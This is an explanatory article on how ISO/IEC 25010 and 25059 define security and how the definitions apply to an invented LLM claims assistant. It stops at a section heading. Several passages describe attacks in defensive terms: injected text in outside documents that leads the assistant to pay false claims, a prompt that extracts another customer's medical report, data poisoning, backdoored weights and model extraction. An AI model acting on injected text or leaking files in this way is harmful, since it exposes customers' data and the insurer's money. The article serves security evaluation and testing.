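# Security as a quality of AI systems: defining and testing protection against unauthorised access and modification

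## What ISO/IEC 25010 means by security

ISO/IEC 25010 is a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that defines quality for software and other computing products. The first edition came out in 2011. The current one, the product-quality volume of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), replaced it in November 2023. The standard divides quality into nine characteristics, including security. Roughly, a secure product gives people and other systems the access to data they should have, and withstands attack. Developers use the standard to write requirements, buyers to set conditions for accepting a product, and testers to decide what to test. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, extends the 2011 edition's scheme to AI systems.

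### Models, measures and evaluations

A quality model is a defined set of characteristics, together with the relationships between them, that people use to specify and evaluate the quality of a product. It is unrelated to a machine-learning model. This definition is close to the wording of 25002, the volume of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024) on quality models in general. According to the same volume, quality models are needed because quality assurance has traditionally concentrated on what a system does and paid far less attention to its other attributes. For example, a team that commissions a payroll system will hardly forget that it must calculate tax, but may well forget to specify who can read the results. A quality model serves as a checklist against such omissions and gives buyers, builders and testers a shared vocabulary.

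25010 belongs to a family of standards called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), numbered from 25000 to 25099. The family's introductory guide, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2014), describes the move to SQuaRE from two older standards, ISO/IEC 9126 and ISO/IEC 14598. The work is split by number:

- 25010 names and defines the qualities.
- 25023 supplies measures, that is, formulas that turn counts from a test or a review into a value.
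- 25040 lays down the procedure for an evaluation.

The standard ISO/IEC 25030 (2019) uses the 25010 model to sort quality requirements and prepare them for measurement.

Suppose the owner of a payroll system wants salaries to stay private. ISO/IEC 25010 calls this quality confidentiality, and 25023 provides ways to measure it. In the draft revision of 25023, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), most measures run from 0 to 1, and values closer to 1 are better. 25040, the evaluation volume of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), divides an evaluation into five stages: define, design, plan, execute and conclude. It also distinguishes four purposes for an evaluation, which are to determine whether the product suits a specific use, qualifies under a quality standard, conforms to its requirements, or suits the market.

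Neither the measures nor the procedure includes a pass mark. In the draft of 25023, ISO/IEC declines to set ranges of values for ratings because these depend on the nature of the product and the needs of its users. It adds that any value also depends on the quality and extent of the testing behind it. 25040 contains no specific test methods. A buyer can therefore learn very little about security from a vendor's claim that its product is "ISO 25010 compliant". Under the first edition of 25010, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), a requirement, specification or evaluation could conform either by using the model or by explaining and mapping any departures from it, so even an evaluation of an insecure product could conform.

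According to arc42, a project that publishes guidance on software architecture, the nine characteristics of the 2023 edition are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

### The definition, clause by clause

In close paraphrase, ISO/IEC 25010:2023 defines security as a product's capability to protect information and data, so that people or other products have the degree of access appropriate to their types and levels of authorisation, and to defend against the attack patterns of malicious actors.

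The capability belongs to a product, which can include software, firmware, hardware, data and communication links, but ISO/IEC 25002 expressly excludes users. A payroll clerk who reads her password to a stranger over the telephone is therefore outside the product, as is the company's rule against doing so. The product's security does depend on whether the password alone is enough to get in, how much the stranger can then see, and whether the system records the visit.

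The definition covers both *information and data*, and a note elsewhere in ISO/IEC 25010 describes information as meaningful data. If the payroll system hides individual salaries but shows every employee the monthly total for his department, it can still reveal information about a salary without showing the record. In a department of two, a man who earns 3,400 and sees a total of 7,100 can work out that his colleague earns 3,700. A note to the definition adds that security applies to data in transmission as well as to stored data, so it also covers the payment file while it travels to the bank.

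The phrase *persons or other products* in ISO/IEC 25010 means that programs need authorisation just as people do. The accounting package that collects totals each month, the backup job and the bank's interface all access payroll data. Each should have its own permission, and a tester who tries only the human logins leaves part of the definition untested.

The definition centres on access *appropriate to their types and levels of authorisation*. A type is most naturally read as a kind of user (employee, clerk, auditor, bank interface), and a level as how far that user's permission reaches. The wording covers too little access as well as too much, since a clerk who cannot open records she is entitled to open also lacks the appropriate degree of access. An older definition in ISO/IEC 9126-1, quoted in a manual from the software vendor Squoring, said explicitly that authorised persons and systems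 "are not denied access". The present text only implies this, and a tester who looks only for excess access will miss it.

The last clause, on *attack patterns by malicious actors*, introduces an opponent who intends harm. The earlier clauses concern who ends up with access, whatever anyone intended, so an employee who opens a colleague's payslip by accident has still exposed a failure. In ordinary security usage, an attack pattern is a recognisable and repeatable method, such as guessing passwords in bulk or typing database commands into a form field. The phrase therefore suggests methods that somebody has already described. An attack that nobody has thought of yet is harder to fit under it, and also harder to test for.

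### The six subcharacteristics

ISO/IEC divide security into six subcharacteristics. The definitions below paraphrase the 2023 text, and the examples come from the same imaginary payroll system.

| Subcharacteristic | What the product can do | In a payroll system |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Make data accessible only to those authorised to have access | An employee can open her own payslip and nobody else's |
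| Integrity | Protect its own state and its data from unauthorised change or deletion, whether malice or computer error is the cause | An overnight job crashes halfway and every salary is still what it was |
| Non-repudiation | Prove that an action or event took place, so that nobody can deny it later | The finance director's digital signature proves that she approved the March pay run |
| Accountability | Let someone trace an entity's actions to that entity alone | A changed bank account number leads back to one named clerk |
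| Authenticity | Prove that a person or resource is what it claims to be | The system checks that the server asking for the payment file really is the bank's |
| Resistance | Keep operating while a malicious actor attacks it | Wages go out on the 28th although somebody is flooding the login page with requests |

Authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation are distinct properties, though readers tend to confuse them because one good login system seems to provide all three. If three clerks share the login "payroll2", the system may have non-repudiation without accountability. A copy of the log entry kept outside the company may prove that someone changed a bank account number at 16:05 on Tuesday, but the records cannot show which clerk did it. If each clerk has a separate login but the system accepts the password "1234", the log will link every change to one person. That may well be the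 wrong person, because such a weak password does not establish authenticity.

In ISO/IEC 25010, integrity covers more than tampering, because unauthorised modification can result from "malicious action or computer error". If a faulty year-end routine overwrites the tax codes of forty employees, the payroll system has an integrity failure and therefore, under the model, a security failure, even though nobody attacked it. The changes are unauthorised because no one gave permission for them.

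If a clerk who is authorised to enter salaries types 52,000 instead of 5,200, the change is still authorised, so the model covers her mistake under user error protection, a subcharacteristic of interaction capability, rather than integrity. If the program reads the correct salary but prints the wrong tax on the payslip, the fault fits best under functional correctness, since the stored data are intact. An evaluator who does not separate such cases will count ordinary bugs in the integrity figures.

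### From five subcharacteristics to six

ISO/IEC 9126 treated security as a subcharacteristic of functionality. In 2011, ISO/IEC 25010 made it one of eight characteristics, with confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability and authenticity as its subcharacteristics. *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010*, a short extract of the model, reproduces the 2011 definition, which ends at levels of authorisation and has no clause on attack. The 2011 model also had no subcharacteristic for resistance.

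The five security subcharacteristics of 2011 already covered theft and tampering, because a product that gives access only to those with permission gives none to an attacker. Ransomware, for example, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, violated integrity because it changes data without authorisation. But the 2011 list missed attacks that neither read nor alter anything. Suppose that on payday someone sends the payroll system so many requests that no clerk can log in. All the data stay secret and correct, the logs are in order, and everyone's identity checks out. A tester would find no security failure using the 2011 list, but would find a failure of resistance using the 2023 list.

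Engineering already had a similar idea. SEBoK's *Survivability (glossary)* (2025), a systems engineering reference entry, quotes a definition by Ellison and colleagues from the late 1990s: a survivable system fulfils its mission in time despite attacks, failures or accidents. Resistance covers only attacks; the 25010 model deals with failures under reliability. The explanatory note on resistance is also narrower than the definition. To improve resistance, ISO/IEC suggest scanning for weaknesses, writing code securely, adding security mechanisms and keeping the product up to date. Most of this work is done before an attack. The note does not give comparable attention to how a product keeps running once an attack has partly succeeded, for example by cutting off the infected part or falling back to a reduced service, though that is surely what "sustain operations while under attack" is about.

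The second edition also corrected the definition of integrity. SEBoK's *Integrity (glossary)* (2025) quotes the 2011 definition, under which integrity meant preventing "unauthorized access to, or modification of, computer programs or data". Under that wording, a stranger who read a salary without changing it breached both confidentiality and integrity. In 2023 ISO/IEC removed access from the definition and added deletion, the state of the system and a reference to computer error. ISO/IEC 25002 recommends that measures for different subcharacteristics should not overlap, as far as possible, but under the 2011 definition one leak could lower the scores for both.

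TMAP, a software testing method, keeps the 2011 list on its website. TMAP's *Quality characteristics* takes the view that the 2023 changes do not improve quality engineering and testing, and advises testers to choose the characteristics relevant to their own product in any case. On security, that judgement seems too harsh. A new heading may change nothing for a team that already attacks its own systems routinely, but many test plans start as a copy of the standard's list, and an entry for "resistance" can prompt those teams to plan an attack test they would not otherwise have considered.

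### Availability and safety

Most introductions to information security start from the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. arc42, for example, lists the triad alongside the ISO definition among the common meanings of "secure". ISO/IEC 25010 places availability under reliability instead of security. It defines availability as the capability of a product to be operational and accessible when needed, and treats it as the combined result of how often the product fails, how well it tolerates faults and how quickly it recovers.

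The model places availability outside security because availability measures uptime regardless of what caused an outage. If the payroll system is down for three hours in a thirty-day month, it has been up for 717 of 720 hours, or 99.6 per cent of the time, whether a burst pipe or a blackmailer took it down. Resistance covers only the blackmailer's attack. The model therefore splits what the triad treats as one thing, and an outage that an attacker causes can count under both availability and resistance. A buyer who wants the whole triad has to select availability separately, because selecting only "security" sets no requirement for uptime when there is no attack. By contrast, the definition that Squoring quotes from ISO/IEC 15288, a standard on how organisations develop and run systems, includes availability and even reliability in security.

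Safety is also separate from security. ISO/IEC added it in 2023 as a ninth characteristic, with operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration as its subcharacteristics. It covers danger to people, property and the environment. A hospital infusion pump that leaks a patient's name is insecure but still safe. If the pump overdoses him because a sensor has worn out, it is unsafe, even if its security is intact. If an intruder changes the dose, both security and safety have failed. The two qualities can also conflict. An electronic door that unlocks when the power fails lets people out of a burning building, but it also lets in a burglar who can cut the power.

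### What follows from calling security a quality

ISO/IEC 25002 defines product quality as the capability to satisfy "stated and implied quality needs when used under specific conditions". Whether a product is secure enough therefore depends on whose needs it has to meet and how it is used. In 2011 ISO/IEC illustrated this with questions for different kinds of user: how secure the system needs to be when someone uses it for its main task, how secure it needs to be after a content provider has updated it or after maintenance, and how secure the output needs to be for a person who receives it without using the system. The same payroll software may be secure enough for a bakery with six staff that runs it on one locked computer, and badly insecure for an employer whose forty thousand employees log in from home.

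Greater security also does not always improve quality. ISO/IEC mention reduced usability as a standard example of a trade-off between characteristics. If the payroll system demands a fresh code for each record, and each code takes ten seconds to type, a clerk with 300 records to process spends fifty minutes of every pay run on codes. She will probably find a workaround, which may be less secure than the old arrangement.

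A quality also comes in degrees, which suits security less well than it suits response time. Suppose testers try a hundred routes to other people's payslips and the system blocks ninety-nine, for a score of 0.99. An attacker needs only the remaining route, and once he has found it he can use it for every payslip in the company. The score measures the share of tested routes that held, and the model gives no way to convert that share into a probability that the salaries will stay private. Degrees still let an evaluator compare two versions of a product or see which subcharacteristic is the weakest, but they need more careful interpretation here than a percentage usually gets.

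Confidentiality and integrity both depend on what is authorised, which someone has to specify. The other four subcharacteristics do not; for example, a tester can check whether the log traces each change to one person without knowing who was entitled to make it. Suppose the owner of a payroll system has written down that employees may read their own payslips, that clerks may read every record and change hours worked, and that the bank's interface may read net pay and account numbers. A tester then finds that heads of department, whom the statement does not mention, can see what their staff earn. This is a confidentiality failure if everything the statement omits is forbidden, but only a gap in the statement if someone forgot to include them. Because ISO/IEC 25010 covers implied needs as well as stated ones, she can argue that a cleaning contractor should not be able to read salaries, since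 no employer wants that. The case of the heads of department is less clear, and she cannot settle it by testing the software.

Whether an action counts as unauthorised depends on how finely the owner has defined the permissions. Suppose a clerk looks up her neighbour's salary out of curiosity. If the rule is "clerks may read every record", her access is authorised and the product has behaved as it should. If the rule is "clerks may read the records they are processing", the same lookup is a breach, and the product can prevent it only if it tracks which records she is processing.

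## How the definition is applied to AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059, the SQuaRE standard for AI systems, keeps the 25010 definition of security unchanged. The first edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) changed the general quality model only where AI systems seemed to differ from other software, because they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt while running. It added five subcharacteristics (functional adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability) and amended one, functional correctness. Evaluators must interpret everything else as in 25010, so they have to work out for themselves what confidentiality means for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

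The amendment to functional correctness also matters for security. According to ISO/IEC, machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances, so evaluators should expect a certain error rate. The definition of confidentiality makes no such allowance, because it requires that only those authorised can access the data. This is not a problem when ordinary code decides who can open a file, but when a language model decides, it leaks data each time it wrongly grants a request. A model that refuses 999 of every 1,000 improper requests scores very well on correctness, but if it receives 5,000 such requests a month, it will hand over a file about five times.

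### The 2023 edition and its successor

Only one of the five additions, intervenability, belongs to security. ISO/IEC define it as the degree to which an operator can intervene in an AI system's functioning in time to prevent harm or hazard.

The first edition of 25059 was published in June 2023, five months before the current edition of 25010. It cites the 2011 edition of 25010 by date, so under ISO's rules only that edition applies. Security in 25059:2023 therefore consists of the five subcharacteristics from 2011 plus intervenability, and does not include resistance or a clause on attack. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved this text without modification on 1 August 2024, according to the European version from ISO/IEC (2024), and national bodies had until February 2025 to adopt it. A European contract that cites "EN ISO/IEC 25059" uses the older definition of security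 unless it also names 25010:2023.

The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), follows the newer 25010 and so includes resistance. Security now has seven subcharacteristics: the six from the general model and intervenability, whose definition is unchanged. The introduction also lists recoverability among the qualities that capture cybersecurity, although the draft's own table puts it under reliability. A buyer who wants cybersecurity in this wider sense has to select from both security and reliability.

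National standards bodies voted on the draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as under development, and CEN forecasts publication for 18 July 2027. The first edition remains current until the new one is published. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a short summary of the standard, already calls the new edition a final draft. It lists the new subcharacteristics next to a definition of security that still lacks the clause on attack.

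### Does intervenability belong under security?

The definition of intervenability mentions neither access nor an attacker. ISO/IEC explain that the key to it is observing the system's state and moving it from an unsafe state to a safe one, which is the language of safety. An invented claims assistant will serve as an example from here on. It is a language model that reads an insurer's claim files and can make small payments. If a bug made it pay the same claim repeatedly and the operator could not switch payments off, intervenability would have failed, even though there was no intruder and nobody had seen a file without authorisation.

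The related concept of user controllability, the degree to which a user can step in appropriately and in time, is classed under usability in the first edition and interaction capability in the draft. ISO/IEC connect both user controllability and intervenability with controllability, which has its own specification, TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024). That specification describes how people or other external agents can observe an AI system, influence it and transfer control of it, with the aim that it behaves predictably and safely. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) matches quality attributes to articles of the EU's law on AI, pairing intervenability with the article on human oversight, and integrity and resistance with the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

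The clause on intervenability gives no reason for placing it under security. One possible explanation is that the 2011 model had no safety characteristic to put it under. (Kelly and colleagues write that it did have one, but ISO/IEC list safety among the additions of 2023.) This does not explain the second edition, because the draft has a safety characteristic, including a subcharacteristic called "fail safe", and still keeps intervenability under security.

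There is a case for keeping intervention under security. An operator who notices that the claims assistant is sending medical reports to a stranger needs to stop it at once. Safety in 25010 covers danger to people, property and the environment, so a data leak fits poorly under it. Intervention also needs authorisation. CEN define a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent" that performs a control, and an attacker could easily shut the system down if anyone could press the stop switch. An attacker who can lock the operators out can continue the attack for as long as they like.

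These arguments support a narrower quality than the one ISO/IEC defined, namely the ability of authorised operators, and nobody else, to intervene during an attack or a leak. Under the current definition, the case against counting intervenability as part of security is stronger. An evaluator should at least report intervenability separately, because a system with an excellent off switch and poor access control could otherwise get a respectable average security score.

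### Security or robustness

ISO/IEC 25010 and ISO/IEC 25059 classify protection against attacks on a model differently. ISO/IEC 25010 treats defence against the attack patterns of malicious actors as part of security. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a subcharacteristic of reliability and defines it as the degree to which an AI system maintains its functional correctness under any circumstances, expressly including external interference and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to mislead the model).

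TS 25058, ISO/IEC's guide to evaluating AI systems (2024), recommends in its clause on robustness that an AI system "handle diverse perceptible and unforeseen attacks". The suggested methods include adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of attacks, and monitoring inputs and outputs for anomalies. The guide follows the first edition of 25059, so its list of security subcharacteristics does not include resistance. That may be why the guide covers attacks under robustness, the only subcharacteristic in the first edition whose description mentions adversarial inputs.

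The placement has practical merits. The engineers who can make a model harder to fool are usually the ones who work on its accuracy, and they use many of the same techniques for both. The phrase "unforeseen attacks" also covers more than "attack patterns" in 25010.

Treating security as part of robustness also has drawbacks. ISO/IEC tell evaluators to measure robustness first under normal operating conditions, with data representative of actual use. If dirt on the lens makes a model get 50 of 10,000 photographs wrong, it scores 99.5 per cent, and the insurer using it can expect about the same score next month. That score does not predict how the model will perform under attack, because an attacker alters one photograph until the model gets it wrong and then uses the same alteration every time. Robustness also concerns only whether results are correct, so it is unaffected by a thief who receives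 accurate answers.

A second edition of TS 25058, which is to include quality measures, is at an early stage, according to ISO/IEC. Its drafters will have to choose between robustness and resistance, because the new 25059 will include both. Meanwhile, an evaluator can start by checking whether anyone read or changed something without authorisation. That is a security failure, whatever the technique, while a wrong result from the model is a robustness failure. A single incident can be both, and some attacks are still hard to classify.

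### Four cases

An intruder signs in to the claims assistant with a claims handler's stolen password and asks for summaries of customers' files. The access is unauthorised because the permission belongs to the handler, not to anyone who knows her password. Confidentiality has failed, and so has authenticity, because the system accepted a false claim of identity. Accountability is also weakened because the log attributes the intruder's requests to the handler. The model summarised the files correctly, but better summaries only reveal more to the intruder.

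Data poisoning means planting data in a training set, or in a collection that the system consults, to change what the system does. Suppose the insurer also has an image classifier that grades car damage, and someone breaks in and changes the labels on 200 of its 40,000 training photographs. The modification is unauthorised, and integrity has failed before anyone trains the model. Kelly and colleagues likewise give poisoning as an example of the intentional alteration that data integrity excludes. An evaluator who asks only who had permission to change the weights will miss the failure, because the training run was authorised.

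It is less clear whether integrity has failed if the attacker puts the mislabelled photographs on his own website and the developer's program collects them from there. Both had permission for what they did, the attacker to change his site and the program to copy it. Integrity fails only if the owner has specified which data may enter the training set. The same applies to a system that keeps learning in use. Every user whose corrections feed back into the model has, in effect, some permission to modify it, and the owner has to specify how much. ISO/IEC 25059 covers such systems under functional adaptability. It warns that a system can reinforce its own earlier mistakes but does not mention that a user could deliberately teach it new ones.

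A robustness test may miss either kind of poisoning. If the false labels create a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger in the input), the model can still grade ordinary photographs as accurately as before.

Suppose a policyholder photographs a small dent in his car, makes changes to the picture that are too faint to see, and uploads it to a classifier, which grades the car as a write-off. He was allowed to upload photographs, the picture was his own, and neither the weights nor any stored record changed without permission. Because there was no unauthorised access or modification, none of the five security subcharacteristics defined in 2011 failed, although the classifier was clearly not robust.

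Under the 2023 edition of 25010, the answer depends on resistance, the capability to "sustain operations while under attack". The classifier kept running throughout, so it met this requirement if "operations" means running, but not if it means doing the job properly. The general definition of security is easier to apply, because the policyholder is a malicious actor and the product did not defend against him. The product can therefore fail on security overall without clearly failing on any one part of it. An evaluator who counts the attack under both robustness and resistance should state this, because one weakness then lowers two scores.

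The result would be different if the classifier controlled a door. Suppose it recognises faces, and an altered picture makes it mistake a stranger for an employee. The technique is the same, but authenticity has now failed, and confidentiality may also fail if there are files behind the door. The result depends more on what the model's output controls than on how the attacker produced it.

A customer signs in to a claims assistant under her own name. She is allowed to ask about her own claim, but she enters a prompt that leads the model to print another customer's medical report. This is unauthorised access and a failure of confidentiality. It is not a failure of authenticity, since she is who she claims to be, and the log may well be correct too.

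It is easy to check the assistant's permission instead of the person's. A test of the file store's access rules would pass, because the request came from the assistant, which was entitled to read the report. The definition in 25010 concerns the access the *person* ends up with. The model answered the question accurately, so whether robustness also failed depends on whether a correct result included keeping customers' files apart. An evaluator who follows TS 25058 and treats the episode only as an attack on the model may record it under reliability, where a data protection officer is unlikely to look for a leaked medical report.

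### An AI agent as one of the "other products"

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, for example by calling other programs. The claims assistant is an AI agent, and the 25010 definition applies to it in two ways. When the insurer evaluates the assistant, the assistant is the product and must limit what customers and staff can reach through it. When the insurer evaluates the claims database or the payment system, the assistant is one of the "other products" whose access must be appropriate to their type and level of authorisation.

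Permissions are harder to choose for an AI agent than for a conventional program. A nightly backup can safely read every file because it does the same thing each night and takes no requests from outsiders. An assistant that handles customers' claims decides which files to open based on the text it has just read, some of which comes from outsiders. If it has permission to read every claim, only the model's own behaviour prevents one customer from getting access to another's file, so the protection is only as reliable as that behaviour.

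The insurer can avoid this by tying the assistant's permission to the customer it is serving. While the assistant is serving the customer in the fourth case, the database releases only her file. Her text may still mislead the model, but the model cannot disclose anyone else's file. However, an assistant limited to one file cannot compare claims across customers to look for fraud. An insurer that wants this comparison could assign it to a separate agent that customers cannot write to directly, although the claim files it reads will still contain text that customers wrote.

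Agents also complicate accountability. ISO/IEC require that the actions of an *entity* be traceable to that entity alone, and a log that records the assistant as the source of a payment meets this requirement. Kelly and colleagues' extended model instead requires that the actions of a *human* be traceable to that human, so the log must also show whose request led to the payment. An investigator would want both names, to identify who misused the assistant and to confirm that the assistant, rather than the customer, sent the payment order.

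### Other ways of sorting the same attacks

The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS sorts the risks differently in its assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). It has six dimensions, three of which deal with attacks. Reliability covers inputs that someone has corrupted or manipulated, explicitly including adversarial examples. Safety and security covers integrity and availability, and data protection covers disclosure to unauthorised persons. This is nearly the reverse of 25010, which puts confidentiality inside security and availability outside it.

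Poretschkin and colleagues separate reliability from security by where the measures are applied. Reliability measures apply to the AI component itself, whereas safety and security measures mostly apply to its "embedding", the ordinary software around it. If training cannot make the insurer's damage classifier immune to altered photographs, the surrounding software can check its output before acting on it, for instance by sending every write-off to a human assessor. This division makes clear who has to fix what, and that a weakness in the model need not cause the insurer a loss.

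Dividing an assessment into separate dimensions can make some security problems easier to miss. An assessor first rates each dimension as low, medium or high, and usually doesn't examine a low-rated dimension further. For safety and security, the rating depends on the injury or financial damage that a malfunction could cause. A chatbot that can do no physical harm and handles no money may therefore receive a low rating, even if it has access to confidential files. The assessor must then rely on the data protection dimension to identify the risk of a leak. An attack that starts with manipulated input and ends in disclosure also crosses two dimensions, so two specialists may each examine only part of it.

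The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats "secure and resilient" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models and training data among the common security concerns. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), first groups attacks by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or, with generative AI, get round restrictions on misuse.

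| Case | Fraunhofer catalogue | NIST taxonomy of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Login left to existing IT security standards; the disclosure is a matter of data protection | Not an attack on machine learning |
| Poisoned training set | Safety and security (integrity and availability) | Poisoning, usually against integrity or availability |
| Altered image | Reliability (robustness) | Evasion, against integrity |
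| Permitted user obtains a file | Data protection | Direct prompting attack, against privacy |

NIST's taxonomy is the best of these schemes for planning attacks, because it has a definite category for the altered image even though nobody broke an access rule. It is a poor guide to failures without an attacker, because it is organised by attackers' goals. It has no category for the routine that overwrites forty tax codes by mistake, which 25010 counts as an integrity failure.

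NIST's taxonomy and ISO/IEC 25010 also define "integrity" differently. In NIST's taxonomy, an attacker violates integrity by making the model produce a wrong output, even without the unauthorised change that 25010 requires for an integrity failure. A supplier could truthfully report that the damage classifier passed every integrity test under the ISO definition and failed half of those under NIST's, so a buyer needs to know which definition a reported result uses.

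## Deciding what to protect, from whom, and how to test it

Since confidentiality and integrity depend on what the owner has authorised, the owner needs to plan before anyone attacks the system. This means listing what needs protecting, writing down who may do what with it, describing the likely attackers, ranking the risks and assigning tests to them.

### The claims assistant

The claims assistant and all the figures about it are invented. An insurer has downloaded an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 60,000 past claims. When someone asks a question, the assistant fetches passages from a retrieval store of 20,000 current claim files and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can also use tools to read a claim, write a note on it and pay up to 500 euros. Employees do not approve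 these payments individually.

Claimants ask about their own claims and upload documents. Handlers, employed by the insurer, each work on a caseload of claims, and three administrators maintain the system. The assistant uses its own account to open files and send payment orders. The model supplier published the original weights and occasionally releases a new version.

### Assets and permissions

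The insurer lists six assets: training data, weights, system instructions, the retrieval store, tool credentials and logs. The system instructions are the standing text the model receives before every conversation. The tool credentials are the keys that give the assistant access to the claims database and the payment system.

The fine-tuned weights need to be kept secret, unlike the original weights, which anyone can download. A model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data, and here those data describe people's accidents and illnesses. Logs also need protection if they record every question and answer, because they soon contain many of the same medical reports as the store.

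| Asset | Who may read it | Who may change it | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Administrators | Two administrators together | Administrators, to fine-tune the model |
| Fine-tuned weights | Administrators | Two administrators together | Claimants and handlers, only by putting questions to the assistant |
| System instructions | Administrators | Two administrators together | The assistant's account, in every conversation |
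| Retrieval store | Claimants: their own file. Handlers: their caseload. The assistant's account: whatever the person it is serving may read | Claimants: add documents to their own file. Handlers: add to and correct their caseload. The assistant's account: add notes to the claim in hand | The assistant's account, to answer the person it is serving |
| Tool credentials | Nobody | Administrators, who can replace them but not view them | The assistant's account, for the claim in hand |
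| Logs | Administrators | Nobody; the system only adds entries | Administrators, to investigate |

The insurer adds that anything not listed in the table is forbidden. This settles in advance the kind of dispute that arose over the heads of department in the payroll example. It also means that the model supplier, which is not in the table, may not read, change or use anything once the insurer has downloaded the weights.

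Writing the table reveals decisions that nobody has made. For instance, administrators are not allowed to read claim files, but a person who maintains a database can normally see its contents. The insurer must either encrypt the files so that administrators cannot read them or change the table to allow them access. The payment limit of "up to 500 euros" also does not restrict the number of payments, so the assistant could pay 500 euros ten times on one claim without breaking the rule. The insurer changes the limit to a total of 500 euros per claim.

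The table has a column on use because someone can be allowed to use an asset but not read it. Claimants, for example, may question the model but not copy its weights. This separation is imperfect because someone who asks enough questions may be able to reconstruct part of a model from its answers, which is known as model extraction.

With six assets, three kinds of action and five parties, the table covers 90 combinations. The tester attempts each action marked "no" to check that it is blocked, and confirms that each action marked "yes" is allowed.

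### Attackers by access

Attackers are easier to describe by their access than by their motives, which the insurer can only guess at. It can work out quite precisely what someone in a given position can reach.

An outsider without an account can still get text to the model, because garages, doctors and other drivers send documents that end up in insurance claim files. A tester simulating an outsider will miss this route if they try only the login page.

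An ordinary user is a claimant with her own login. She can ask as many questions as she likes, see each answer and try again with different wording. Anyone who takes out a policy and reports a scratched bumper can get this access.

The supplier never logs in, but the insurer downloads whatever the supplier has trained into the weights, and cannot read them as it would read program code to see what they will do. Someone who breaks into the supplier's systems can affect the assistant in the same way. The makers of the software libraries that the assistant runs on can also affect it, though to a lesser extent.

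An insider may be a handler, who sees several hundred files as part of her job, or an administrator, who can replace the weights. Requiring two administrators to make a change stops one dishonest administrator but not two who work together.

An outsider who steals a handler's password gains the handler's access, so the insurer needs to test what each kind of access allows, whoever holds it. Knowledge of the model is even easier to gain than access. Because the original model is public, all these attackers can run their own copy and practise on it for months without leaving any trace in the insurer's logs.

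### Ranking the risks

In November 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 42119-2, a specification for testing AI systems that makes risk the main basis for choosing tests. It applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. The three requirements most relevant here are that testers must follow the test processes in 29119-2, document the testing as 29119-3 specifies, and determine an appropriate treatment for every risk that testing can at least partly address. Testers may use the lists of qualities in 25010 and 25059 as checklists for finding the risks.

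ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a negative event. The insurer scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores.

| Risk | Attacker | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant gets another customer's file through the assistant | Ordinary user | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| A handler reads files outside her caseload | Insider | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Text in a document from outside makes the assistant pay a false claim | Outsider | 4 | 2 | 8 |
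| An administrator changes the system instructions and hides it | Insider | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A flood of requests stops the assistant | Outsider | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The downloaded weights contain a backdoor | Supplier | 1 | 5 | 5 |

According to ISO/IEC, likelihood can depend on factors such as the quality of the requirements, the abilities of the staff, the complexity of the system and historical information. These factors suit accidental faults better than attacks. A new system has no history, and a newly published attack technique can raise a likelihood rating from 2 to 4 within a day. For attacks, it is more useful to ask how many people have the necessary access, what resources an attempt takes and what they stand to gain. The insurer therefore rates the first risk well above the fourth, since it has thousands of claimants and only three administrators.

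The products are useful for sorting risks and little else. A risk that scores 16 is not twice as bad as one that scores 8, and a single careless rating can move a risk several places. The insurer gave the false payment a severity of 2 because the assistant can pay no more than 500 euros on a claim. But if the same text works on 100 claims, the loss can reach 50,000 euros, which warrants a severity of 4 and moves the risk into a tie for first place.

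The backdoor ranks last because its likelihood was scored as 1, but that score is a guess, since nobody at the insurer knows the real likelihood. Multiplying it by a severity of 5 gives a product that is no more reliable than the guess. A sensible rule is to test every risk with a severity of 5 at least once, whatever its product.

Some risks are not worth testing for. No test will show whether two administrators are going to conspire, so the insurer can accept that risk, insure against it or prepare a plan in case it happens. ISO/IEC allow all three as alternatives to testing. They also warn that treating one risk can cause or increase another. For example, requiring two administrators to approve each change makes a secret change harder, but it also prevents an administrator working alone on a Sunday night from quickly correcting a harmful instruction.

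An older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), covers some of the same topics. It offers guidelines, mainly for testers new to AI, whereas TS 42119-2 sets requirements for tests. It also starts from a different difficulty, the *test oracle problem*, in which testers often cannot tell whether a test has passed because they do not know what the AI system's correct output would have been. Its table of contents lists adversarial examples but not security. It defines an adversarial example as an input made by slightly altering one that works, which excludes a claimant's plain-language request for somebody else's file.

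The oracle problem, the lack of an expected result to test against, is less troublesome in access testing than in most AI testing. Handlers might disagree about the best summary of a claim, but they can all see whether the summary contains another customer's diagnosis, and testers can check the permission table to see whether it should. The table is less help with the false payment, because someone still has to judge whether the claim was false.

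### Placing the tests

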